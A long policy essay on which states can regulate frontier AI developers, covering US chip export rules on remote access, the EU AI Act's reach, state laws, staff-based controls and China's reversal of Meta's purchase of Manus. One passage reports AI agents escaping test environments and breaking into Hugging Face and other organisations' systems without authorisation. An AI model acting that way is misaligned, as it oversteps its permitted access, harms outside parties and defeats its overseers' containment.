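A cluster of 760 H100s would draw about one megawatt, while the largest AI data centres draw hundreds. At 40 per cent of peak speed, it could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. The sample developer's planned run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations is about 76 times larger. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can still adapt an existing model or run a finished one for a modest number of users, but it cannot train a leading model in any reasonable time.

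The measure covers computing speed but not rental time. A customer that rents 700 H100s for two years stays below the threshold, while one that rents 1,500 for a month exceeds it, despite getting less than a tenth as much computing. If the aim is to limit training, a threshold on total operations would be more exact, but a supplier would have to know in advance how long each customer will stay, whereas it can count chips on the day it ships them.

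The provision on linked data centres deals with most split training runs. Each site in the sample developer's four-country run would need 14,500 H100s, about 19 times the threshold. To stay below the threshold everywhere, the developer would have to spread the run over 77 sites. Those sites would have to exchange data to train one model, which might make them linked. Knowledge is again the weak point, because a supplier to one site may not know that the other 76 exist.

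### The five countries

A separate part of the November rule sets the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The requirement depends on the destination because the American government sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in these countries. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

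According to Stan, the exemption for American-headquartered groups depends on monthly reports, which Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor has to make. As long as the reports arrive, an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for one. Through the reports, the American government regularly learns where the exempt chips go.

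The exemption covers only the destination. If the American company in Johor rents more than 760 H100s to a Chinese developer, section 744.24 applies to it as it would to anyone else. Section 744.24 does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting computing power from chips in Virginia, because the rule concerns foreign data centres and a chip that never leaves the United States is not an export.

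### The argument over authority

The Remote Access Security Act would address that gap by adding remote access to the activities the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Officials could then regulate the renting of a chip wherever it was located. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The January 2026 version, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22, does not seem to have become law.

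Opponents of the November rule can argue from the bill that the Bureau lacks power over remote access, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the Bureau already had. The government can answer that section 744.24 regulates exports, re-exports and transfers of physical chips, which the 2018 Act plainly covers, and that the customer's remote access is only the reason for refusing them. That answer is strong for new shipments, fairly strong for a change of tenant, and weakest for data centres that were serving Chinese customers before November. A challenger would also have trouble getting a court to hear the case, because the 2018 Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies.

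In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, including equipment they had made under licence from American firms. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state cannot claim jurisdiction over people because they control goods or technology abroad. In September a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch company with an American parent to deliver its goods despite the ban. It found that none of the nationality, protective and effects principles justified the American measure. The administration withdrew the ban in November.

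By the same reasoning, the United States has no more right to choose a Malaysian data centre's tenants than Malaysia has to choose an American one's. American lawyers can reply that a state may decide what leaves its territory and on what terms, and that a buyer agrees to those terms by accepting the chips. They can also invoke the protective principle, since the Bureau of Industry and Security bases the rule on risks such as new weapons of mass destruction and coordinated cyber-espionage.

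The argument from consent is good for a company that buys chips today, but weak for one that bought them in 2024, when, under the Bureau's opinions, it could rent them to anybody. It is also weak for chips that went straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. But the United States does not need this argument to make the rule effective. It can punish a foreign operator from Washington by refusing to supply more chips, so the *Lotus* rule against enforcing the law on foreign soil is no obstacle. Few operators can do without Nvidia's next generation of chips.

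China is not in a strong position to object on principle. In October 2025 it announced export controls on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, and the controls relied on much the same theory. It suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce.

### Reactions to the rule

EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry responded on 17 November by warning of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. The rule pleased some of the U.S. legislators who had pressed for stricter controls. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chair John Moolenaar welcomed it as an important step.

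The South-East Asian governments were more careful. Ang quotes Singapore as saying that it did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get round other countries' laws. Singapore was also asking American officials for details and talking to the companies affected. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said that the country had prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for re-exporting American goods to China, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment.

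Malaysia had begun to act before the rule appeared. On 13 November its trade ministry announced that it was checking with customs whether companies had re-exported any of the chips brought into the country, and whether any re-exports were lawful. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit and 30 days' notice for exports and transshipments of advanced American AI chips, so its law also uses chip origin as a connecting factor. However, the permit requirement does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia, which are the subject of the remote access rule.

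These governments have good commercial reasons to cooperate and their own laws to enforce. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading suppliers about the final destination of servers. In their responses, the four governments promised to watch for diverted chips and dishonest companies, but none offered to take on the larger job of supervising what foreign tenants train.

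Companies were still working out what the rule required. Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data centre company Digital Realty, said the day after its release that "it's still an interim rule". The rule is already in force, but businesses have until 19 January 2027 to comment, and Morrison Foerster recommends that they focus on the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

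### Applying the rule to the sample developer

If the sample developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Beijing, section 744.24 covers the developer even though it is registered in Singapore and has researchers in London. The American cloud company can bring chips into Malaysia under the exemption for American businesses, but on these facts it needs a licence to use them for this customer.

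| Situation | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
|---|---|
| The cloud company orders new chips for the developer's run | Yes, before the chips are shipped |
| The chips were already in Malaysia, and the developer becomes a customer in 2027 | Yes, because their use changes |
| The developer was already renting them before 19 November 2026 | Yes, by 17 February 2027, if the service is to continue |
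| The developer rents 700 H100s at one unlinked site | No |
| The developer uses the chips only to recommend products to shoppers | No |
| Investors in London buy the developer and run it from there | No |
| The developer's shares move to London investors, but a company in Beijing remains its ultimate parent | Yes |

The last two rows depend on facts that an American cloud company may find difficult to check. If the developer presents a London head office and new shareholders, the cloud company has to judge whether they are genuine. If they are not, the company's "knowledge" will be an issue.

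The developer could also look for chips outside American control, but these are hard to find. The Bureau warned in May 2025 that using even Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American rules, reasoning that their makers had probably used American technology without permission. A data centre in Malaysia that hopes to buy from Nvidia again has much more reason to take the warning seriously than one in China.

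### Access without responsibility

Suppose the rule works as its drafters intended. The cloud company applies for a licence, the Bureau refuses it, and the developer does not train its model in Malaysia. No government has examined the developer's plans for safety or taken on a duty to do so. If the developer finds enough chips in China, the United States has no further role, and China has no new duty to account to other states for the training run.

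If the Bureau grants the licence instead, it can attach conditions, such as regular reports or limits on what the developer trains. The United States would then know more about the training run than Malaysia or Singapore would, but it would still have no duty to share what it knew or to answer for the result. Once the model was finished, the developer could release it from London without a further licence under the rule, since the Bureau has abandoned its control on weights.

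Which customers the rule covers also has little to do with how dangerous a particular model is. Section 744.24 would not apply if a British company trained a model with alarming abilities on 50,000 chips in Malaysia, but a Chinese company that wanted 1,000 of them to forecast the weather would need a licence. That makes sense for a rule about strategic competition, where the government cares who gains the computing power, but an agreement on AI safety would have to cover the British company too.

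The rule comes closest to state responsibility in its threat against countries that tolerate evasion. The United States says it will watch for such countries and may restrict their exports, require new licences for chips or lower their status in its export control system. Malaysia could suffer these penalties if it ignored a front company in Johor. But it would answer only to the United States, for breaches of US law, under a standard it had no part in setting. It could also satisfy the United States completely by keeping Chinese tenants out while letting everyone else train whatever they liked.

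An AI agreement could use the same leverage differently. Its members could license large shipments of chips, and large changes in their use, only when a member state had accepted responsibility for the customer in writing. The sample developer would then have to persuade China, Singapore or some other government to accept responsibility for it before its run began, and a developer that no state would accept responsibility for would have no chips. The arrangement would depend on the United States, which would have to apply it to American developers as well as foreign ones. It would also weaken as other countries learned to make chips of similar quality. If several governments were willing to accept responsibility for the same developer, it could pick the least demanding, unless the agreement specified which of them had to accept.

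## Obligations attached to markets and to staff

The American rule on remote access works because data centres want more American chips. The European Union has similar leverage over developers that want European customers. It can set conditions for selling an AI model in the EU, regardless of where the developer is registered or where it trained the model.

### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

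According to *Article 2* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the company is established outside Europe. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks. Under the Act, the company that offers such a model is its provider. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, even free of charge.

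The sample developer is a provider because it has customers in the EU. It would also have the Act's heavier duties, because the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶, twenty times that threshold. Providers of such models must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

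Whether the Act applies does not depend on where a provider has its headquarters, but a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it offers a model there. Under Article 54 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps its technical documents for ten years and answers the regulator's questions. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the law must resign and tell the regulator why. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the models pose systemic risk.

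The requirement to appoint a representative gives European officials somewhere to send their orders. They have no authority in Singapore or Beijing, but they can write to an office in Dublin or Vienna. The requirement does not give them anyone in Europe who answers for the model, because the representative can be a single lawyer and the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on providers. If the representative resigns, the regulator receives a warning but loses its local address for the provider.

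The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, which gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for refusing at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €15 million. Article 101 does not specify whether a parent company's turnover counts. EU courts have counted the whole group's turnover in data protection cases, and if they did the same here, the turnover of a parent in Beijing could raise the maximum fine for a developer.

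The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the tests work. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the machines that host it, and everything the provider's own employees can see. It can make the provider switch off logging so that the provider does not learn what the testers are looking for. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. These are wide powers for a small staff. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

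The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not seem to have done so yet, and it calls informal dialogue with providers its first choice.

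### Providers with no assets in Europe

If a provider has an office or a bank account in the EU, the Commission can collect a fine through the national courts. Courts elsewhere generally refuse to collect another government's fines, so the sample developer could ignore a demand for payment sent to Singapore. The Commission's July regulation allows five years to enforce a fine but does not explain how to collect one from a company that owns nothing in Europe.

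Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition service from photographs on the internet. The French, Italian and Greek data protection authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that European law applies to it. The authorities seem to have collected little or none of the money.

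A developer with paying customers in Europe is more exposed than Clearview. A court can seize the money those customers owe it, and a ban would cost it future sales. The companies that deliver the service may also cooperate with regulators. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek how it handled users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. But Italians could still reach the website, and anyone could download the model's weights. A recall has little effect once European users have copies of the weights.

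A provider can also leave the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer an upcoming set of Llama models in the EU because it found the regulatory environment there too unpredictable. A developer that leaves gives up its European revenue, but it can keep training models elsewhere, and the EU no longer has leverage over it.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws on the most powerful models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both use computing power and revenue to distinguish large developers from small ones, as MultiState's *How States Are Approaching AI Developer Definitions in AI Legislation* explains. The revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so a small subsidiary of a rich group counts as large.

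SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The definition does not mention California, but other law limits the act's reach. The US Constitution prevents a state's courts from hearing a case against a company that has no meaningful contact with the state, and courts presume that California's laws do not cover conduct wholly outside California. The RAISE Act contains its own limit, applying only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Either a team of researchers in Manhattan or customers in New York could be enough to bring a model under the act.

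| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie to the territory | Offering a model on the EU market | None in the definition; general legal limits apply | Developing, deploying or operating a model at least partly in New York |
| Do headquarters matter? | Only for the duty to appoint a representative | No | No |
| Training compute for the main safety duties | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
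| Revenue for the main safety duties | No minimum | More than $500 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Is the sample developer covered? | Yes | Probably not, unless it does business in California | Not without staff, computers or users in New York |

Headquarters still matter for enforcement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have theirs in California, so the state's attorney general can sue them there. The same law might cover a Chinese developer with a few Californian customers, but the state would find it harder to collect a $1 million fine from that developer, which could more easily ignore it.

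### One lead authority for each company

A market rule gives every state where a model is sold a claim to regulate the developer. The EU faced a smaller version of this problem when it wrote the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its personal data law, which took effect in 2018. Each member state has its own data protection authority, so a company with customers throughout the EU could have faced 27 or more investigations of the same conduct.

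The GDPR gives a multinational developer one lead data protection authority, in the country of its "main establishment", which is normally where it has its central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides how it uses personal data and has the power to carry those decisions out, that office counts instead. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision, and the other authorities have four weeks to object. If they cannot agree, a board of all the authorities settles the dispute by vote. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, which is why several countries could fine Clearview separately.

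A registered office in a country does not always make that country's regulator the lead authority. When the French authority fined Google €50 million in January 2019, Google argued that the case belonged to the Irish regulator because its European headquarters were in Ireland. The French authority replied that the Irish office did not yet have the power to make the relevant decisions, and France's highest administrative court agreed. The day after the fine, Google moved responsibility for its European users' data to the Irish company, and from then on it had an Irish lead authority. The test therefore required decision-making power as well as an office, but Google could meet it by reorganising.

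Ireland's low corporate tax had already attracted many other companies. The Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that the commission had sent draft decisions to its counterparts in only four of the 164 major cross-border cases it led, leaving 98 per cent unresolved. The commission disputed the group's account of its work.

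By January 2026, Ireland had imposed about €4 billion of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, according to the law firm DLA Piper, but some of the largest came about because other European authorities intervened. In 2021, Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, and the final fine was €225 million after other authorities objected. In 2023, it proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States. The European Data Protection Board overruled it, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion, the largest fine under the GDPR. Most of the companies appealed, and press reports in early 2026 put the amount Ireland had collected at about €20 million.

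A generous explanation is that Ireland had the hardest cases and the best-funded opponents. Leniency probably also played a part, since its counterparts pushed for heavier penalties so often. The authority of a country of five million people became the main supervisor of services that some 450 million people use, so its delays held up enforcement across the EU.

In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation changing this procedure. From April 2027, authorities will have 15 months to complete most cross-border investigations, with up to 12 more for complex ones, and the lead authority will have to share its view of a case earlier. For the largest online platforms and for general-purpose AI, the EU has largely abandoned the lead-state model and made the Commission the main supervisor. Amendments to the AI Act in July 2026 centralized supervision further. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*,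 the AI Office alone now supervises most AI products whose provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities help with inspections.

States negotiating an AI agreement have no equivalent of the European Commission to take over supervision. If they assign each developer to one state, they should expect developers to base themselves wherever the terms suit them, and they will need deadlines and a way for other members to overrule a lenient supervisor. The main-establishment test is worth borrowing if the supervisor checks where a company makes its decisions instead of accepting the address it gives.

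### Before a model is on sale

Obligations attached to a market begin when a developer offers its model there. By then training is over, and the developer may have been using the model internally for months. Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The Act's preamble also excludes a developer's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights.

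In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, adds that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. No customer was using the models in these tests.

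*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, citing Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. Lawyers argue that the research exemption puts such testing outside the Act.

The Commission can argue that the provider's duty to manage systemic risk covers a model's whole life, at least if the model is later sold in Europe. Its 2025 guidelines start that life with the main training run. Providers must also notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the Commission confirms in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission could also argue that the exemption does not apply when a model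 breaks into a real company, because it does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That argument is strained, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an escape is an accident.

None of these arguments covers a developer that never plans to sell in Europe. If the sample developer kept its model in-house to write software or trade shares, and sold nothing based on it to Europeans, the AI Office would have almost no basis to intervene. Some proposed agreements would ban imports of uncertified AI, but those bans would not apply to a model that nobody imports.

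SB 53 has a smaller gap because its definition of a developer depends on training rather than sale. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send summaries to California's emergency services office, normally every three months. California can impose this duty because the main developers are already there. A state whose only tie to a developer is its customers would struggle to enforce it.

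### American controls on staff

Because staff are present during training, a state with jurisdiction over them can act before any sale. Two sets of US export rules apply to people as well as goods.

Under the first, the deemed export rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An American company that shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese engineer in its California office has therefore exported the design to China. Permanent residents and some refugees are exempt. A similar rule applies when someone abroad shares the technology with a national of a third country, so a company in London may need an American licence before it shows American technology to a Chinese colleague.

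Deemed-export rules have little effect on most AI work today. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explain that when the United States restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new controls, except for nationals of Iran, North Korea and Syria. The Bureau does not seem to have withdrawn the general exemption. Older controls on some chipmaking technology still require licences for foreign engineers. But published research falls outside the rules, and since the November 2026 repeal no special control covers the weights of advanced models. A Chinese researcher at an American AI company can therefore usually work on its models without an export licence.

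The second set restricts what "U.S. persons" do, wherever they do it. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. Since 2022 they have needed a licence to help supply or service equipment for China's most advanced chip plants, even if the equipment has no American content. The 2022 guidance exempts clerical work such as arranging shipment, unless the person knows of a violation.

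Within days of the rule's publication, the Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. Some people gave up their American ties instead. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese chip-equipment maker AMEC, had become an American citizen, but by 2025 his company listed him as a Chinese national.

Training a model is not in itself restricted for Americans, but the Bureau's May 2025 warning about military uses applies to them as well as to suppliers. An American researcher in London who helps a Beijing-owned developer build a commercial chatbot needs no licence under these rules. If the researcher learns that the model is meant for Chinese military intelligence, the work may become illegal, even though the developer, its computers and its office are outside the United States.

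### Why staff cannot settle who answers for a company

An agreement could make the state that hosts the largest share of a developer's researchers responsible for that developer. Suppose a company has 120 researchers in London, 100 in Beijing and 80 in Singapore. The United Kingdom, with 40 per cent of them, would answer for the company. If 15 researchers moved from London to Beijing, China would have 115 and the United Kingdom 105, and responsibility would pass to China, even in the middle of a training run.

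The count would also be easy to dispute, because someone would have to decide whether to include contractors, safety testers and people who work from home in a fourth country. And the state with the most researchers may have little power over the company. The British government can question the people who test a model in London, but those testers may not set its budget, own its weights or hold the passwords to the cluster in Malaysia.

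A state's power over individuals is much stronger. It can call them as witnesses, search their offices, and prosecute them if they break its law. Employees also know things that the machines' records don't show, such as why the company skipped a test. California protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. A British law could require researchers in London to refuse work on a training run that no state had approved.

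States gain the most leverage over a company by targeting its senior people. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Telegram has its headquarters in Dubai and had a reputation for ignoring official requests. The following month it announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. Durov denied that the change was major, so the arrest may not fully account for it. The Dutch authority, unable to make Clearview pay, has also looked into whether it can hold the company's directors personally liable.

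Governments can abuse this power. In September 2021, Russia threatened to prosecute named local employees of Apple and Google unless the companies removed an opposition voting app, and both removed it. China reportedly restricted the travel of Manus's founders in 2026 while it reviewed the company's sale. An agreement that relied on personal liability would need to limit it to people with the authority to prevent a breach. It would also need to protect junior staff from being used as leverage in disputes between governments. A more orderly way to hold individuals responsible is to oblige states to punish their own nationals for what they do abroad, as some treaties already do.

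### Testing both links on the sample developer

Suppose China, Singapore and Malaysia stay out of an AI agreement, while the EU and the United Kingdom join. The EU can demand safety tests from the developer before the developer sells the model to Europeans, and it can ban sales if the developer refuses. But it cannot enter the data centre in Malaysia. The EU would also need to join in its own right. Otherwise, the agreement would need a rule for choosing among 27 member states with equally good claims. If the developer later sold its model worldwide, every member of the agreement would have a claim based on its market.

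The United Kingdom can interview the researchers during the training run and forbid them to continue, so it could reasonably answer for what they do in London. But making it answer for the whole developer would give it a reason to drive the team away, perhaps to a country that has not joined, where inspectors could no longer speak to them.

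## When two states claim the same developer

A developer's old home state may still claim it after it moves its staff abroad. This happened to Manus, which makes an AI agent that can do tasks such as market research and writing software with little supervision. Manus has Chinese founders and had its headquarters in Singapore when the American company Meta bought it at the end of 2025. Four months later, China ordered Meta and Manus to undo the sale.

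### The move and the sale

Teams in Beijing and Wuhan developed the agent, according to Yicai Global's *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says*. Peng, Shen and Sun (2026), partners at a Beijing law firm, write in *Behind the Prohibition of Foreign Investment in the Manus Acquisition* that Beijing Red Butterfly Technology launched it in March 2025. The founder and other investors owned that company through a chain of companies in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong. But Google's app store lists a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., as the developer. That company dates from about 2023, according to a Chinese lawyer's analysis published by Chambers, a legal directory. So even before the move, officials in China and Singapore could each have identified a local company as the developer.

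In spring 2025 the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus. The US Treasury, which polices American investment in Chinese AI, asked about the deal, and Manus left for Singapore almost immediately, according to Semafor's *Singapore-washing isn’t over. Manus may have just done it wrong* (2026). Peng and colleagues say the group decided in June to move its headquarters, then transferred its core staff and technology in stages. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

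Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Meta said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

### The Chinese order

On 8 January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it would check whether Manus's sale to Meta complied with Chinese law, as Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on investigation of Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) reported. The rules it listed included those on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment.

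In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, reportedly called two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules, then told them they could not leave China, according to a *Financial Times* account summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The *Wall Street Journal* described the restriction as guidance rather than a formal ban. A foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), and China does not seem to have published any order restricting the founders' travel.

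On 27 April, the NDRC's office for the security review of foreign investment prohibited the foreign acquisition of the Manus "project" and told the parties to cancel it. The office issued its decision in a single sentence, without giving reasons or citing a specific law. In its alert *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), the American law firm O'Melveny infers that the legal basis was China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, because the office's job is to apply them. According to O'Melveny, China had never before used the Measures to undo a completed deal.

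China's Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment (*外商投资安全审查办法*) apply to investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly". In fields such as important information technology, the parties must notify the review office before a foreigner gains actual control of a company. A foreigner has control if it holds at least half the shares, or if it holds fewer but its votes can heavily influence the board. If the office prohibits a deal that has already closed, the parties must restore the situation that existed before the deal. They cannot appeal, because Chinese law makes such decisions final.

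O'Melveny explains why other laws were less useful. Export controls can stop a transfer of technology but cannot reverse the sale of a company. A merger review would have required evidence of harm to competition and a published explanation.

It is doubtful whether this counts as an investment in China, since Meta had bought a Singaporean business that had already moved its main operations out of China. Peng and colleagues answer that Chinese officials look at the substance of a deal and treat the move and the sale as one arrangement. Their article appeared in *Beijing Review*, a state magazine, so it is probably close to the official view. But the decision does not confirm this reasoning, and no court can test it.

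Semafor also reports that Beijing had approved the move to Singapore. If so, the move is harder to describe as the first step in an evasion, though officials could reply that they had approved a new head office and not a sale to Meta. Manus sold itself about six months after deciding to move, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether a much longer wait, such as six years, would have satisfied officials.

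### The facts on each side

The decision gives no reasons, so the best evidence of what China relied on comes from people close to the government. *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case*, published by the newsletter Geopolitechs, summarises a state-media commentary by Shen, one of the three lawyers. Shen says that officials assessing the risks in such a review ask whether the technology is critical, whether the core team did its research in China, and where the data came from. Zhu (2026), a policy researcher writing for the state broadcaster CGTN, stresses Chinese engineers and local infrastructure.

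| Fact | State it pointed to |
|---|---|
| Teams in Beijing and Wuhan developed the agent | China |
| The founders are Chinese | China |
| In early 2025 the main founder still held 28 per cent of a Beijing company whose engineers had built an early version | China |
| The company listed as the agent's developer is registered in Singapore | Singapore |
| Headquarters and most of the core team were in Singapore from mid-2025 | Singapore |
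| Benchmark led a funding round and placed a partner on the board | United States |
| Meta owned the business from December 2025 | United States |

None of the usual tests of corporate nationality depends on where a product was developed. Origin has one clear advantage as a connecting factor, which is that a company cannot change it by relocating. But the tie also never expires, however little of the company remains in the country. Origin can also be hard to establish. Ji said in March 2025 that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude and on versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the same test could have linked one of the underlying models to the United States. Manus is therefore imperfect evidence of how China would treat a company that trains its own large models, though China would presumably be at least as protective of one.

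### What Singapore and Washington said

Singapore had the best formal claim but made little use of it. In February, a member of parliament asked whether the country's competition authority was examining Meta's purchase of Manus. The Ministry of Trade and Industry replied that it was not, in *Written reply to PQ on review on local AI start-up Manus' acquisition* (2026). The companies had not notified the authority, and it saw no sign of harm to competition. In July, more than two months after the Chinese order, Singaporean minister Chee Hong Tat said that China's intervention had not broken local law and that Singapore respected the security concerns of both China and the United States, according to Caixin's *Singapore Says China Didn’t Violate Local Laws by Blocking the Meta-Manus Deal* (2026).

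A White House spokesman responded to the order by promising to defend American technology companies against "undue foreign interference of any sort". The US government does not seem to have taken any action against the order. In 2025 the Treasury had asked whether an American investment in Manus broke rules on Chinese AI, but a year later the White House treated the loss of Manus as a problem for American business.

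China could enforce the order without sending anyone to Singapore. Two of the founders were reportedly unable to leave China, and Semafor notes that Meta earns billions of dollars a year from advertising revenue in China, which it may not have wanted to risk. Meta said the deal had complied with the law but prepared to undo it anyway.

### Undoing the sale

In early June, Meta cut off Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus said that it would become independent again and would delete the data that some users had generated since the sale, though they could save a copy first and restore it afterwards, according to Cheng (2026) in *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through*.

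The founders formally took charge again on 1 September. Earlier shareholders, including the Chinese technology company Tencent, had bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). In October, Manus's parent, Butterfly Effect, raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The $639m in the headline is in Singapore dollars.

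Manus had also considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026), which cites a June report by The Information. It does not seem to have announced doing so. The October funding does not show whether it did, because companies in both Beijing and Singapore have used the name Butterfly Effect. Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, describes the company as a Chinese competitor again, which is a fair description of its market position but does not establish where it is registered.

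The order could not restore everything. Shares can go back to their former owners, but Chambers doubts that companies can cleanly separate teams and systems they have already merged. Meta's engineers also still know whatever they learned from Manus between December and June.

### Control without responsibility

China decided who could own Manus, but it did not agree to answer for what Manus's agents do. Suppose a customer in Germany asks an agent to collect competitors' prices, and the agent breaks into a rival's server to get them. If Germany complained, China could reply that a Singaporean company runs the agent, and nothing in the April order would contradict that.

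General international law would not help Germany much. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state answers for private conduct that it instructs, directs or controls. The International Court of Justice has interpreted this strictly, requiring effective control of the particular operation in which the breach occurred, and reversing a sale of shares falls well short of directing or controlling a break-in.

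The United States acted similarly with TikTok. It used a 2024 law to force ByteDance to give up control of the app's American business. A joint venture with a majority of American investors took over in January 2026, and ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. The United States government did not offer to take responsibility towards other countries for how the app operated afterwards.

An AI agreement could attach responsibility to such claims. A member that blocked or reversed the sale of a developer based abroad, on the ground that the developer was really its own, could become responsible for that developer until another member took over. China then couldn't treat Manus as Chinese when Meta wanted to buy it and as Singaporean when one of its agents caused harm. Governments would probably resist this provision because they value the freedom to intervene without taking on duties. They might accept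 a narrower one that exempted ordinary reviews of foreign investment at home.

### Orders that contradict each other

Manus could obey every government involved, because none had ordered it to stay with Meta. When states only forbid things, the strictest state usually prevails. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, that the US Department of Justice would have allowed with limited changes. Chambers notes that the companies had made European approval a condition of the deal, so the Commission's refusal ended the deal worldwide.

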